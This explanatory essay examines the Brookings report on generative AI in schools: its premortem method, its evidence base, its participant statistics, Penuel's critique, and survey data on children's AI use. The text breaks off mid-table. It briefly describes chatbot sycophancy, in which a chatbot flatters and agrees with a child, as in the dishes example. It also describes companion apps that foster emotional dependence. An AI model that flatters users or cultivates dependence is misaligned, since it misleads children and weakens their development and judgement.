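# The Brookings report on generative AI in schools: its finding that risks outweigh benefits, and the evidence

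## The report and the ideas it relies on

*A new direction for students in an AI world* is a report on generative AI in children's education that the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, D.C., released on January 14, 2026. Its subtitle, "Prosper, prepare, protect", gives the headings for its twelve recommendations. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The report's central finding is that "the risks of utilizing generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits", a judgement that Brookings limited to AI "at this point in its trajectory".

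The finding concerns the tools children have now, how they use them and where both seem to be heading. Brookings did not predict that AI must harm children, and it called the damage so far fixable. "Children" here means people under 18. "Education" includes what they do at home as well as in class, so the finding still covers a girl whose school has no AI if a chatbot does her homework. The headline of an NPR story published by Michigan Public, *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says*, is narrower than the finding because it mentions only schools. In the slide version of *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, Burns, Winthrop and colleagues quote a member of the study's steering committee on the difference between use in school and outside it: "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are."

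Mary Burns, Rebecca Winthrop, Natasha Luther, Emma Venetis and Rida Karim wrote the report for the Center for Universal Education, the part of Brookings that works on schooling around the world. Winthrop directs the center, and Karim was a student at the University of Virginia, according to Brookings' notice of the launch event. The center set up its Global Task Force on AI in Education in September 2024, during the UN General Assembly meetings in New York. Brookings says the members came from governments, international bodies, teachers' organisations, philanthropy, business, and student and family groups. Over about 18 months, the task force heard from 505 people in 50 countries, reviewed more than 400 studies and ran a Delphi panel, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds.

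### Why a premortem

The task force called its study a premortem. In a premortem, a team supposes that its project has failed by some future date, such as 2035, and asks why. The members list possible causes, sort them into groups, and work back to the present to decide which ones to deal with first.

The Brookings team did not want to repeat the experience of social media. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *AI Is Breaking Education. Rebecca Winthrop Has the Blueprint to Fix It*, Winthrop said that teachers and parents had no say when those platforms arrived, although specialists already knew that social comparison can harm adolescents. Punya Mishra, an education researcher who sat on the task force, recalls in *An AI Premortem* (2026) that he promoted social media in classrooms without considering polarisation or mental health. There was also a psychological reason to begin by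 assuming failure, which makes worries harder to dismiss. Brookings' *Imagining failure to attain success* argues that people with a common goal overrate their chances and that doubters keep quiet among enthusiasts.

A premortem is therefore useful for finding risks but not for weighing them against benefits. People asked to assume that a project has failed will list many reasons for the failure, whether or not the project is sound. Brookings asked the task force what the risks of AI are and how to prevent them while making the most of the technology, so both questions start from risks. Burns and colleagues add a separate question about benefits in their slides, and they quote warm praise from teachers, including one who calls AI a favourite colleague. But the claim that risks "overshadow" benefits is a comparison, so it needs support from outside the premortem. The center's staff also conceded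 that people tend to imagine tomorrow's problems as versions of yesterday's, and this caution applies to the social media analogy too.

### The working vocabulary

Burns and colleagues count seven kinds of product as generative AI, including planning tools for teachers, adaptive learning systems, general-purpose chatbots and companion platforms. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Brookings' tip sheet for parents, *When AI helps learning, and when it gets in the way* (2026), gives the example of a pupil using generative AI to turn her science notes into practice quiz questions. The report does not apply the category strictly, because it includes intelligent tutoring systems among the benefits. Brookings' *The world needs a ‘premortem’ on generative AI* (2024) describes these systems as software that had given students personalised feedback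 for years before ChatGPT. Evidence for the older tutors does not automatically apply to chatbots.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Winthrop worries about the pupil who is set an essay, types a couple of sentences into a chatbot and hands in what comes back. That pupil skips finding evidence, judging which side it favours and building an argument, all of which take practice. Winthrop now thinks "offloading" is the wrong word for children, because they cannot hand over a skill they have not yet acquired. In Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), she prefers "cognitive stunting", meaning that thinking skills never fully develop because a tool did the work that would have built them. She compares this to the stunted growth of children who do not get enough food. Cognitive stunting remains a hypothesis with no agreed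 measure, and Winthrop spends much of the article calling for one.

The instructional core is the working relationship between student, teacher and content, to which Brookings adds parents. For example, a teacher reads a pupil's account of an experiment, sees that he has confused heat with temperature and sends him back to the apparatus. Burns and colleagues judge AI by its effect on that relationship. They call learning AI-enriched when AI brings more people into the core, adds to what they can do or supports the exchanges between them, as when software helps a dyslexic child access the class reading. AI-diminished learning is the reverse. The parents' tip sheet gives the example of a pupil who suspects that her teacher used AI to grade her essay and stops trusting the comments. Both terms describe outcomes, so it takes evidence to show which one a given tool produces.

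Wide use of AI is children's unsupervised use of general-purpose chatbots and companions that weren't designed for learning, as when a pupil opens a chatbot on a school laptop, pastes in the maths worksheet and copies out the answers. Narrow use is the use of a vetted AI tool for a set purpose within a teacher's lesson plan. In an interview with Vilcarino (2026) in *The Risks and Rewards of AI in School*, Winthrop gives the example of a child using an interactive textbook who has read a paragraph over and over without understanding it, and asks for a different explanation. Burns and colleagues report that benefits appear to come from narrow use and risks from wide use. Winthrop says in *We're Raising the First AI Generation. They're Pushing Back* that the task force borrowed the terms from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns over the design of technology.

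The distinction combines several things that can vary independently: who built the tool and for what purpose, whether an adult is present, and how tightly the teacher has set the task. A planned exercise in which a class questions ordinary ChatGPT under a teacher's supervision is narrow in some of these respects and wide in others. A narrow design also does not guarantee a good result. In Brookings' *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026), Winthrop describes a programme in Estonia that gave students in grades 11 and 12 a version of ChatGPT adapted to support reasoning. After a year, 73.4% of teachers agreed that students could turn in high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it. The students could presumably still use ordinary chatbots, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the adapted version.

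### Three premises

Whether an effect counts as a benefit or a harm depends on one's view of the purpose of education, and the authors state three premises about that purpose. AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study Part I*, a guide for teachers, quotes them briefly in English. Brookings' *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026), the Chinese edition of the official summary, explains the reasoning behind them.

The Brookings report treats cognitive, social and emotional development as linked. Children need language and self-control to deal with other people. A child who can manage her feelings can also pay attention and persist, and her relationships give her a reason to learn. On this view, an AI companion that a teenager talks to at night is relevant to education even if they never discuss schoolwork.

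The report also relies on the idea that schools serve several purposes. Children go to school to learn academic subjects, but they also learn to see another person's point of view and settle disagreements, and they prepare for work and citizenship. Schools also look after children while their parents work. A reader who thinks of school mainly as a place to learn mathematics and reading could accept every fact in the report and still weigh the risks and benefits differently, because some of the risks would matter less or not at all.

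Finally, Brookings denies that technology alone transforms education. It argues that decades of spending on technology have brought mixed results at best, and that technology helps most as one part of a carefully designed plan. On this view, adopting an AI tool achieves nothing in itself, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to bring it into a school.

### Six benefits and six risks

Burns and colleagues list six benefits. The first is access, for instance to individual attention for children in crowded classrooms. AI can also save teachers time on planning, grading and administration. It can improve learning outcomes, especially in reading for second-language learners and in drafting written work. It can adjust teaching to each student's needs, and it can make learning more accessible to disabled and neurodivergent children. Winthrop told Vilcarino about children with aphasia,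 a language disorder, who made synthetic copies of their own voices and could then communicate in class. Finally, AI can improve assessment. One teacher described a platform that marked a student's exam and then highlighted the areas she still needed to work on.

The first risk the report lists is to cognitive development, and it includes offloading and declines in knowledge, reading, writing and critical thinking. The risk to social and emotional development comes largely from AI companions and from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. In Michigan Public's story, Winthrop gives the example of a child who complains about having to wash the dishes. The chatbot sympathises, while a friend would say that he washes dishes all the time himself. Trust suffers when teachers doubt that students did their own work and students doubt that teachers graded it. The safety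 risks include data harvesting, breaches, sexualised content and surveillance. Dependence means a loss of autonomy, and some students told Winthrop that they could no longer start homework on their own. The sixth risk is inequality, partly because richer schools can pay for more accurate models.

The Brookings report's lists of benefits and risks can't simply be subtracted from each other, because some items overlap. Fairness between rich and poor appears on both lists, as wider access and as deeper inequality. Dependence and cognitive decline also overlap, because according to the report, offloading thinking to AI makes students more dependent on it, which leads them to offload more. The report does not claim to have tallied the benefits and risks. It bases its verdict on a difference in kind, since damage to a child's basic development may keep her from enjoying the benefits at all.

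### What each kind of evidence can establish

The items on these lists are supported by very different kinds of evidence. The National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026) describes a review by William Penuel of the University of Colorado Boulder, who objected that the report does not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type. Brookings acknowledged that there are few rigorous long-term studies of AI's effects on students' learning and well-being.

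Researchers learn from interviews how people understand their own situations. One student told the task force, "It's easy. You don't need to (use) your brain." The remark suggests a way AI might do harm, but we can't tell from it how many students would agree or whether that student's thinking had got worse.

A survey can show how common a behaviour or an opinion is if the sample resembles the population and the question is clear. Michigan Public's story cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, in which nearly one in five high-school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI. Because the question also covered people they knew, a single well-known case in a school could account for dozens of those answers, so the figure is not the share of students with an AI partner.

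A correlation is a statistical link between two measurements, such as the one Winthrop cites between heavier use of AI tools and lower critical-thinking scores. That link could arise because AI weakens thinking, but it could equally arise because weaker thinkers rely more on AI, or because low motivation causes both. Researchers can adjust for other possible causes they have measured, but they can't confidently adjust for those they have missed.

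A randomised trial avoids this difficulty. Researchers randomly assign people or schools to use a tool or not. This makes the groups alike on average in motivation, ability and everything else, so the researchers can attribute a later difference to the tool. The meaning of that difference depends on the test. Suppose that half a class may write essays with a chatbot and the other half may not. If the chatbot group hands in better essays, the tool helps people produce essays. To find out who learned more, the researchers must take the tool away and test everyone again, which measures unassisted performance. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a Stanford overview of research on primary and secondary education, reports that AI tools often improve performance during use without a consistent gain in what students can do independently.

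The same overview describes many of the studies as short, narrow in what they measure, and set in universities or outside the United States. Even a flawless trial on undergraduates over one afternoon is weak evidence of how three years of chatbot use affects an eleven-year-old. For some risks, a lack of trials is not evidence of safety because trials may never be possible, since no ethics board would let researchers assign children to a flattering AI companion for years.

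But the number of causal studies is growing quickly. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, also at Stanford, counted 20 papers in their March 2026 review and 52 in their latest update. The papers include quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare groups already separated by circumstances such as the timing of a policy. The new papers date from October 2025 to June 2026, and the task force finished its literature review in October 2025.

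Researchers often express the result of a trial as an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations:

effect size = (average with the tool − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the group with the tool averages 73 points, the other group averages 70 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 3 divided by 10, or 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the first group then outscores about 62% of the second. Effect sizes let a reader compare studies that used different tests, but the comparison requires care because a short quiz on exactly the material the tool covered tends to produce a larger effect size than a broad exam. It also matters whether students could use the tool during the test.

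## How the study was carried out

The Brookings team began with premortem exercises in December 2024 and spent most of 2025 gathering evidence. In its slides, Brookings gives this order of work:

| Date | Step | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Premortem exercises begin | The task force |
| January to September 2025 | Interviews | 226 students, parents and educators |
| January to September 2025 | Focus groups | 71 experts |
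| January to September 2025 | Consultations | 232 other interested people |
| June to August 2025 | Delphi panels | 21 education leaders and AI specialists |
| September 2025 | Comments on the draft report and recommendations | The steering committee |

The premortem exercises came first, so the team probably began its interviews with a list of feared failures in mind. That is a sensible way to prepare for interviews about risk, but it can also lead interviewers to steer people towards the answers they expect. A parent asked "How does your child use AI?" may talk about homework help, which is less likely to come up if the question is "What worries you about AI?" The summary and slides don't include the interview questions, so readers of those documents can't tell which kind people were asked.

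The stages also overlapped. According to Brookings' task force page, the main analysis began in June 2025, at least three months before the interviews ended. Qualitative researchers often work this way because early answers help them decide what to ask next. But the Delphi panellists finished in August, so they can't have judged the complete set of interviews. The same page lists the drafting of the report as October to December, after the steering committee had commented, so the committee presumably saw an early version.

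The center planned a two-year initiative, according to *CUE Founds Global Task Force on AI and Education*, an announcement by the Council for Exceptional Children, an American association for special education. The report appeared only 16 months after the task force's launch, because the center wanted to finish before schools settled into habits with AI. This left the team no time to follow the same children over several school years.

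### The 505 participants

Brookings' *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes* (2026), the Spanish edition of the official summary, gives 505 as the number of people who took part in interviews, focus groups and consultations, and lists the Delphi panel separately. But the slides' figures for those three activities add up to 529, or 550 with the 21 panellists. Most likely, 505 counts each person once, and about two dozen people took part in more than one activity. However, the slides describe the 505 as "participations", which would count a person twice if they took part in two activities. Neither document explains the difference between 505 and 529, which is less than 5% and affects no finding.

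One slide charts the risks that participants named and gives the size of each group: 117 teachers, 68 students, 41 parents and 72 experts. The teachers, students and parents add up to 226, the number of interviewees, so teachers were just over half of the interviewees and students 30%. Students were about 13% of all participants, unless the 232 people consulted included more of them.

Much of the study's information about children came from adults. Teachers are well placed to report what happens to schoolwork, but they see little of what teenagers type to companion apps at night, and parents may not see it either.

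Spread evenly across the fifty countries, the 226 interviewees would come to four or five per country, and the 68 students to fewer than two. These numbers are too small to support comparisons between countries. Brookings doesn't list the countries in its summary or slides, or show how many people came from each, so a reader can't tell whether a few countries supplied most of the answers.

The students' ages are also unclear. The Council for Exceptional Children's announcement describes a range from early childhood to secondary school, but the slides do not divide the 68 students by age. This matters because a six-year-old and a seventeen-year-old use AI very differently.

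Brookings doesn't explain in these documents how it recruited participants. The center works with partners in more than 70 countries, whose networks would have been an obvious place to look. Parents recruited through an education charity probably think about schooling more than most parents do, and they may be more worried or more excited about AI. Other recruitment methods would introduce different biases, so readers can't correct for the bias without knowing which method was used.

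Brookings also ran an internal survey of 303 teachers in the United States and India. *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools*, by a teacher who writes online as fitzyhistory (2026), quotes the full report on this survey. These teachers probably don't belong to the 505, because the slides list no survey among the methods and 303 people are too many for any of the listed activities.

Charting interview responses requires coding them, or sorting open-ended answers into categories, which takes judgement. If a student says that she can't begin an essay without a chatbot, one coder might categorize the remark as dependence and another as cognitive development. Researchers usually guard against this by writing down their rules, having two people code the same answers separately and reporting how often they agree. Brookings gives no such rules or agreement figures in its slides, so small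 differences between the bars on its chart deserve little weight. The slides also have no matching chart of the benefits that participants named, so they don't show how often participants named benefits compared with risks.

### The Delphi panel

Anonymity keeps a minister or a famous professor on a Delphi panel from swaying the rest, and repeated rounds let panellists change their minds without embarrassment. Many organisers want the experts to reach consensus and set a threshold for it in advance, such as 75% agreement. In a policy Delphi, organisers use the rounds to identify disagreements and the reasons for them.

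Brookings does not say in its summary or slides what the panel of 21 was for, how many rounds it ran or what questions the panellists answered. It is therefore unclear whether they voted on the claim that risks overshadow benefits, or how many would have agreed with it.

The recommendation brief that Brookings published in March 2026 cites individual members of the Delphi panel, with "Delphi panelist" in brackets where other citations give the author and date of a published study. One panellist proposed that biology students debate gene editing using Stoicism, utilitarianism and other schools of philosophy. Another described AI as an ally for skilled teachers that should not drive learning. These suggestions are thoughtful, but each is one person's advice, and such passages don't show how widely the other panellists shared it.

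A Delphi panel can also produce numbers. Each of the 21 panellists could have rated how likely and how large each of the six benefits and six risks was, but the summary and slides contain no such ratings. Although the ratings would still have been opinions, and experts can share a mistake, they would have let a reader rank the benefits and risks against one another and see where the panellists disagreed.

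### The literature review

Brookings calls its reading of more than 400 articles and studies a "close review". It does not call it a systematic review, which is more demanding. Researchers doing a systematic review decide beforehand which databases and terms to search and what a study must contain to qualify. They record how many papers they rejected and why, and they usually grade the ones they keep. These steps are meant to stop reviewers from picking the studies they like and to let someone else repeat the search.

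Brookings gives no search terms, selection criteria or quality grades in its summary and slides. It also doesn't divide the 400 studies by subject or type, so readers can't tell how many were about children, how many were about generative AI, or how many could establish cause and effect. Probably few could establish cause and effect, since Stanford's March 2026 review of causal studies found only 20 papers, which would be 5% of the 400 even if Brookings had included them all.

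The ten endnotes to the Spanish summary give some idea of the mixture of sources, though they are not a fair sample of all 400. Brookings cites reports by UNESCO and the OECD, a working paper on 2.5 million fifteen-year-olds in 82 countries, a TechCrunch news item and an essay from The Conversation. It cites only a consultant's newsletter for the statement that research finds technology most useful inside carefully designed plans. The newsletter may summarise sound research, but readers have to look up the notes to discover that this claim and the one about 82 countries have such different support.

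### Members and money

The five authors did the research, and the task force advised them. Mishra, a task force member, thanks the authors for "orchestrating and conducting the work" and describes his own part as a contribution. The steering committee then commented on the draft and its recommendations. Brookings's task force page lists the kinds of organisation that members came from but does not name the members.

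The task force included representatives from business, and Brookings lists technology developers and funders among the people it consulted. Their presence is reasonable, since developers know things about their products that teachers don't, but it also means that some participants had a commercial interest in the outcome.

On the report's landing page, Brookings doesn't identify who paid for the study or whether a technology company contributed. It gives only a general notice that "a diverse array of funders" supports the institution and that each publication represents the views of its authors alone. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who also used an expert panel, were more specific in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They declare that their core team had no competing interests, and warn that some panellists may hold positions in organisations with commercial or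 policy interests in AI.

The report's verdict hardly seems a favour to the industry, since no seller of classroom chatbots would want to read that their risks overshadow their benefits. A funder's influence is more likely to show in the recommendations. Brookings asks companies to redesign their platforms and governments to regulate them, and companies would care a great deal how strict those requests were. There is no sign in the documents that a funder softened them, but a list of the project's funders would let readers judge.

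### What the design can and cannot show

Interviews are good for discovering how a harm might come about. Brookings' *AI's future for students is in our hands* describes one example. A chatbot makes an assignment easy, and the student gets a better grade for less effort. Because students are inclined to take shortcuts and schools reward finished work, the student uses the chatbot for the next assignment too, and eventually comes to depend on it. A student who has lived through this sequence can describe every step to a researcher who might never have thought of it from test scores alone.

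The breadth of the sample helps here. If people in very different school systems who haven't met describe the same sequence, it is unlikely to be peculiar to one school or one country's exams. They may all have read similar news stories, though, so their accounts aren't fully independent. *Learning in the Age of Cognitive Delegation*, an article from the Spanish digital-education programme ProFuturo, similarly treats the method as a way to map where AI might lead, not to measure its impact.

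The study can't establish how common any of these harms are. Suppose that Brookings had drawn its 68 students at random from all the students in the world. A result near 50% would still have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points in either direction:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 68) ≈ 0.12

With the factor 1.96, the range within the margin would contain the true figure in about 95 of every 100 such samples. For the 41 parents, the margin would be about 15 points. These margins assume a random sample. Nothing in the summary or slides suggests that the participants were one, and if they were not, the true error could be much larger and could not be calculated from the formula. A percentage from the interviews describes the people Brookings interviewed and should not be read as an estimate for students in general.

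The interviews also included no test of skill before and after AI use, so they yield no effect sizes. People are poor judges of how large a harm is. A student may believe that AI has ruined her writing when a test would find little or no change, or she may fail to notice a large change.

Interviews also can't settle whether AI caused the changes that teachers describe. A teacher who finds that essays have got worse since 2022 is comparing today's pupils with earlier ones. Today's pupils have chatbots, but many also missed months of school during the pandemic and grew up with phones. The teacher has no comparison class that had the same experiences without AI.

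Brookings uses causal language about AI's harms. Its task force page refers to "the damages" AI "has already caused", and its commentary says offloading and dependency are "atrophying students' learning". Interviews can't establish causation, so these claims have to rest on the published studies. It therefore matters how carefully the authors separated strong studies from weak ones. Their most prominent academic critic raised this issue.

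### Penuel's criticism

Penuel (2026) assessed the report in *NEPC Review* for the National Education Policy Center, a university research centre that publishes expert reviews of think tank reports. He is a professor of learning sciences. According to the journal *Education Review*, which reprinted the piece, he spent 13 years directing evaluation research at a technology and learning centre of the research institute SRI International. The Great Lakes Center for Education Research and Practice paid for part of the review.

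According to the National Education Policy Center's summary, Penuel praised the range of people and research that Brookings drew on, and found the report useful for anticipating benefits and harms. But he argued that because Brookings did not weigh evidence by quality or type, it ended up "leaving readers to draw divergent conclusions". He also criticised the recommendations as hard to put into practice.

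Readers could quote the report accurately and still reach different conclusions. One who trusts only trials will notice how few there are and conclude that the case against AI is unproven, while one who trusts teachers' experience will find plenty of alarm and conclude that schools should act at once. A system for grading the evidence would not make them agree, but it would show them that they disagree about which evidence to trust rather than what the evidence is.

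The Brookings report acknowledged the limits of its evidence when it came out, two months before Penuel's review. It said that long-term research is scarce and, in the summary, that nobody, including the people who build AI, can predict the technology's dangers or benefits precisely. The authors expected some of their information to be out of date by the day of publication, and they offered their findings as a first look at where education is heading. In their commentary, they called the report "the opening of a conversation" and said it was not meant to be the last word.

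These statements answer part of the criticism, since it is unreasonable to fault Brookings for lacking long-term evidence that didn't exist. But they don't explain why the authors didn't grade the existing evidence. Grading is most useful when good studies are rare, because it lets readers see which few claims have firm support. In a page or two, the authors could have marked each benefit and risk with the best kind of evidence behind it, whether a trial, a correlation, a survey or testimony. The modest framing also doesn't fit well with the headline finding. An invitation to a conversation usually leaves the main question open, but Brookings answered it, and news reports passed on that answer.

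One reasonable objection to strict grading is that the usual scales put randomised trials at the top. Applied mechanically, they would have ranked risks that researchers can't ethically test, such as dependence on a companion app, at the bottom. Readers might have found a low ranking reassuring. Brookings could have avoided this by reporting the strength of the evidence separately from how hard researchers had looked for harm, which would have distinguished untested risks from those tested with no harm found.

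Penuel also regretted that the authors were reluctant to judge decisively whether AI's future benefits could outweigh its current risks. But a firmer forecast would have been less credible than their cautious one unless they had first graded the evidence.

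## What students, parents, teachers and experts said

When Brookings asked people about the risks of AI, students talked mostly about harm to their own thinking, while experts talked more about safety. Participants also said AI helped, often in the same subjects where they feared harm.

### Help with reading, writing and planning

According to Michigan Public, teachers said that AI can adjust a passage to a pupil's reading level, which is especially useful to children learning a second language. They said it also offers privacy to pupils who struggle in large groups.

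Teachers said AI can help pupils get past writer's block, then organise a draft and correct its grammar, and later edit and rewrite it. But they said the tool should support pupils' effort, not do the work for them.

In Brookings' slides, one teacher describes many neurodivergent pupils who struggle with timing, pacing and structure. Once shown suitable prompts, these pupils use AI to help them plan, and they like that "they can ask as many questions as they want". A student who felt cut off from knowledge available abroad said, "With AI, we can catch up just like learners in other countries." The slides attribute one remark, that AI explains things better, to a parent, a student and a teacher.

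All these speakers describe what pupils can do while they have the tool. That may be enough for planning support, since a pupil who will always find structure difficult can reasonably keep using an aid, as a short-sighted pupil keeps wearing glasses. It is less clearly enough for writing, because schools teach drafting so that pupils can eventually do it alone.

### Lost effort, memory, reading and writing

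Some teachers described the losses in sweeping terms. One told the researchers, "Students can't reason. They can't think. They can't solve problems" (Fortune, 2026). According to ClassCloud, an AI company that writes a newsletter for school districts, others saw students "dissociating" from their work by taking no notes, skipping the readings and not listening in class. ClassCloud has an interest in blaming general consumer tools, as it does, because it recommends AI built for education, but teachers can easily observe the behaviour it lists.

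One teacher asked, if students can hand in something made elsewhere and get credit for it, "what purpose do they have to actually learn?" By this reasoning, schools are partly to blame because they give the credit. The question appears in Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI’s risks in education*, which first ran at The 74, a nonprofit news site.

Winthrop writes in her Brookings article on cognitive stunting that educators report "digital amnesia", in which students struggle to remember what was in an assignment even shortly after turning it in. A plausible explanation is that they didn't write it. But students forgot their schoolwork before chatbots existed, and one secondary student described school to the researchers as "memorize, recite, forget".

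The complaints about reading and writing concern much the same uses of AI that drew praise. AVID Open Access, in its guide to the report's chapter on risks, explains that students who have AI simplify or summarise a long text skip the hard part of reading it. Yet teachers recommended simplifying texts for second-language learners. Teachers also valued AI's help in organising a draft, but worried that novice writers would come to rely on it and skip "forming logical arguments and understanding subject matter". *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly*, a post by a high-school English teacher, quotes that passage from the report.

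So the benefits and harms come from the same features of the software. A simplified history chapter may let a newly arrived child learn some history that week, but a fluent classmate who uses it just to finish sooner loses reading practice. Whether participants described a gain or a loss depended on the pupil and on what the lesson was meant to teach.

The English teacher who wrote the post began teaching about three weeks before ChatGPT came out and has since seen a growing share of students pass off AI work as their own. The teacher's account is useful testimony about copying, but not about whether earlier students wrote better.

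Disengagement has other causes too. In *About AI and Kids* (2026), the Center for Humane Technology cites a survey of more than 65,000 American students by Brookings and Transcend, an education nonprofit. Roughly half of the middle and high school students reported learning experiences likely to encourage coasting. The Center presents this as the state of schools before AI arrived, but the survey dates from 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. It doesn't by itself establish whether the disengagement or AI came first.

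### How often each group named each risk

Brookings sorted the risks that participants named and charted them by group. The percentages below for thinking and safety come from the chart, as reported by fitzyhistory, the teacher who read the full report. Those for emotional harm and trust come from Piedmont Exedra, and the group sizes come from Brookings' slides. A dash means that neither fitzyhistory nor Piedmont Exedra gives the figure.

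| Risk | Students | Parents | Teachers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to thinking | 65% | 46% | 44% | 18% |
| Safety | – | 3% | 6% | 27% |
| Emotional harm | 7% | – | nearly 20% | – |
| Loss of trust | – | – | 16% | – |
| People in the group | 68 | 41 | 117 | 72 |

Writers have interpreted the 65% figure in three ways. Futurism reported that 65% of the students surveyed were concerned about cognitive decline. fitzyhistory wrote that 65% of students identified harm to thinking as the primary risk, which is a stronger claim because a student can worry about a risk without ranking it first. The Center for Humane Technology described the harm as "appearing in 65% of student responses", which suggests a share of responses rather than of students.

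The arithmetic supports the Center's version. Of the 72 experts, 19 would be 26% and 20 would be 28%, so no whole number of experts naming safety gives the chart's 27%. The parents' 3% is also impossible, since one parent in 41 is 2% and two are 5%. The percentages therefore can't be plain shares of the people in each group. They would fit if one expert and two parents had given no usable answer, or if Brookings had adjusted its rounding to make each group add up to 100%. Most likely, though, Brookings counted answers, and many people gave more than one.

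The difference matters a good deal. In Brookings' slides, harm to thinking has seven subheadings, including declines in reading, in writing and in creativity, so a student who mentions all three might contribute three answers. Suppose that 26 of the 68 students did this and that the other 42 each named one different risk:

26 × 3 = 78 answers about thinking

42 × 1 = 42 answers about other risks

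78 ÷ (78 + 42) = 65%

In this case only 26 of the 68 students, or 38%, would have mentioned harm to thinking. If instead all 68 had mentioned it once and given 37 other answers between them, the share would again be 65% (68 of 105 answers). The published percentage is therefore compatible with either a minority of the students or all of them having raised it.

The small percentages are based on very few responses. If the 41 parents named 70 risks in total, two answers about safety would make 3%, and one parent could have given both. If the 7% figure for students who mentioned emotional harm counts people, five students would be enough to produce it. The table therefore doesn't show that teachers worry about safety twice as much as parents do.

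### Counting harms against benefits

Counting how often participants named harms and benefits wouldn't establish the report's verdict that the risks outweigh the benefits. Suppose that 56% of all responses named harms and 44% named benefits. That would show only that harms came up somewhat more often.

A count gives every answer the same weight, so a teacher who says AI writes her worksheets adds one benefit, and a parent who fears his son will never learn to reason adds one harm. If the average benefit mattered twice as much as the average harm, the 44 benefits would outweigh the 56 harms by 88 to 56. If the average harm mattered more than the average benefit, the harms would outweigh the benefits by more than the count shows. Nobody could weigh the two sides unless participants also said how large and how likely each effect was.

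The answers also differ in kind. "AI helped me plan this essay" is a report of something that happened, while "my students may forget how to write" is a prediction. A tally would count both as things that had happened. The study's focus on risks would also skew a tally, but Brookings did not base its verdict on one.

### Why students and experts differed

The share for harm to thinking was 47 percentage points higher among students than among experts, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. If these were random samples and the percentages were shares of people, the margin of error on that gap would be about 14 points. The two-point gap between parents and teachers would be too small to distinguish from chance.

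The gap may reflect how many risks each person named rather than a disagreement. Harm to thinking makes up all of a student's answers if he names nothing else, but only a fifth of an expert's answers if she also names privacy, bias, surveillance and inequality. If all 72 experts had named five or six risks, including harm to thinking, it would have made up between 17% and 20% of their answers, which is what the chart shows. The setting could have encouraged experts to name more risks. Brookings interviewed students but heard from most of its experts in focus groups, where people often look for another point when the previous speaker has already made the obvious one.

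fitzyhistory prefers an explanation from direct experience, and argues that students are the real experts on what AI does to learning. There is something to this. A student notices when she can't explain her own essay, but she won't see a company storing her data. A specialist in privacy is in the opposite position.

The Digital Wellness Lab (2026) studied teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States. Brazilian teenagers used AI most and were the most positive about it, while French teenagers were the most sceptical and had integrated it least into their daily lives. This is weak evidence against the explanation that experience of AI teaches people to fear it. Optimists may choose to use AI more, the three countries differ in many other ways, and teenagers can like a tool while still noticing that it makes them lazy.

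The Brookings report suggests that few students (7%) mentioned emotional harm from chatbots either because they weren't becoming emotionally dependent or because they lacked "the self-reflective capacity" to notice. Students may also be unable to notice how AI affects their thinking. It would therefore take separate evidence about each kind of harm to conclude that the 65% who mentioned harm to thinking were right, but that students are overlooking emotional harm.

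People would also give different answers to different questions. The London School of Economics announced a study of children and generative AI in the global South that started from children's rights, including privacy and protection from exploitation. Many children in that study reported inaccurate answers and biased or harmful content, and they proposed better privacy controls. So children do talk about safety when researchers approach the subject that way. But framing doesn't explain everything. Winthrop said in AI for Education's webinar *Best Practices for Building AI Awareness in Young Learners* that the Brookings report centred on how to protect and prepare children, yet safety made up only 3% of the risks that parents named.

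The 65% describes the kinds of risk students named, not how pessimistic they were, so it doesn't show whether Brookings heard from unusually worried students. A student who thinks AI is mostly good can still name a risk when asked, and harm to thinking may be the first that comes to mind. Surveys of young people's mood have mixed results, none of which contradicts the 65%. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, found teenagers in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain generally more optimistic than their parents. CSBA's *Survey findings show parents and students agree on many facets of AI-use* reports the same pattern from a Common Sense Media survey of American children aged 12 to 17. But the Brookings Institution's *Enhancing student agency through school AI councils* (2026) cites a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation in which fewer than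 one in five young people felt hopeful about AI.

Students may raise harm to their thinking because adults keep mentioning it. The Brookings Institution's article on school councils describes students at a school in Lucknow, India, who set up an AI task force after the school's founder, a Brookings fellow, taught them about cognitive offloading. The article also cites a 2025 global survey in which damage to intelligence, creativity and critical thinking was among young people's top concerns. Winthrop says the report uses "cognitive offloading" and "cognitive decline" because participants described their experiences in those terms. This also suggests adult influence, since few teenagers would come up with such phrases unprompted.

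According to the same article, students told Brookings that they turn to AI when an assignment feels like busywork, when they are overwhelmed or out of time, or when they feel pressure to keep up with their peers. These details probably come from their own habits, even if they learned from adults how to describe the harm.

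## How widely children and teachers use AI

The reasons students gave Brookings for turning to AI don't show how many of them do so. For that, researchers need surveys and usage records. In its slides, Brookings collects survey results from seven countries:

| Country | Ages | What the survey counted | Share | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 9–17 | Has used ChatGPT | 58% | 2024 |
| Australia | 14–17 | Has used a generative AI tool | 94% | 2025 |
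| Singapore | 13–17 | Uses generative AI at least once a week | 80% | 2024 |
| South Korea | 13–19 | Has used ChatGPT | 95% | 2024 |
| Taiwan | Junior and senior high school | Uses AI at least once a week | 58% | 2025 |
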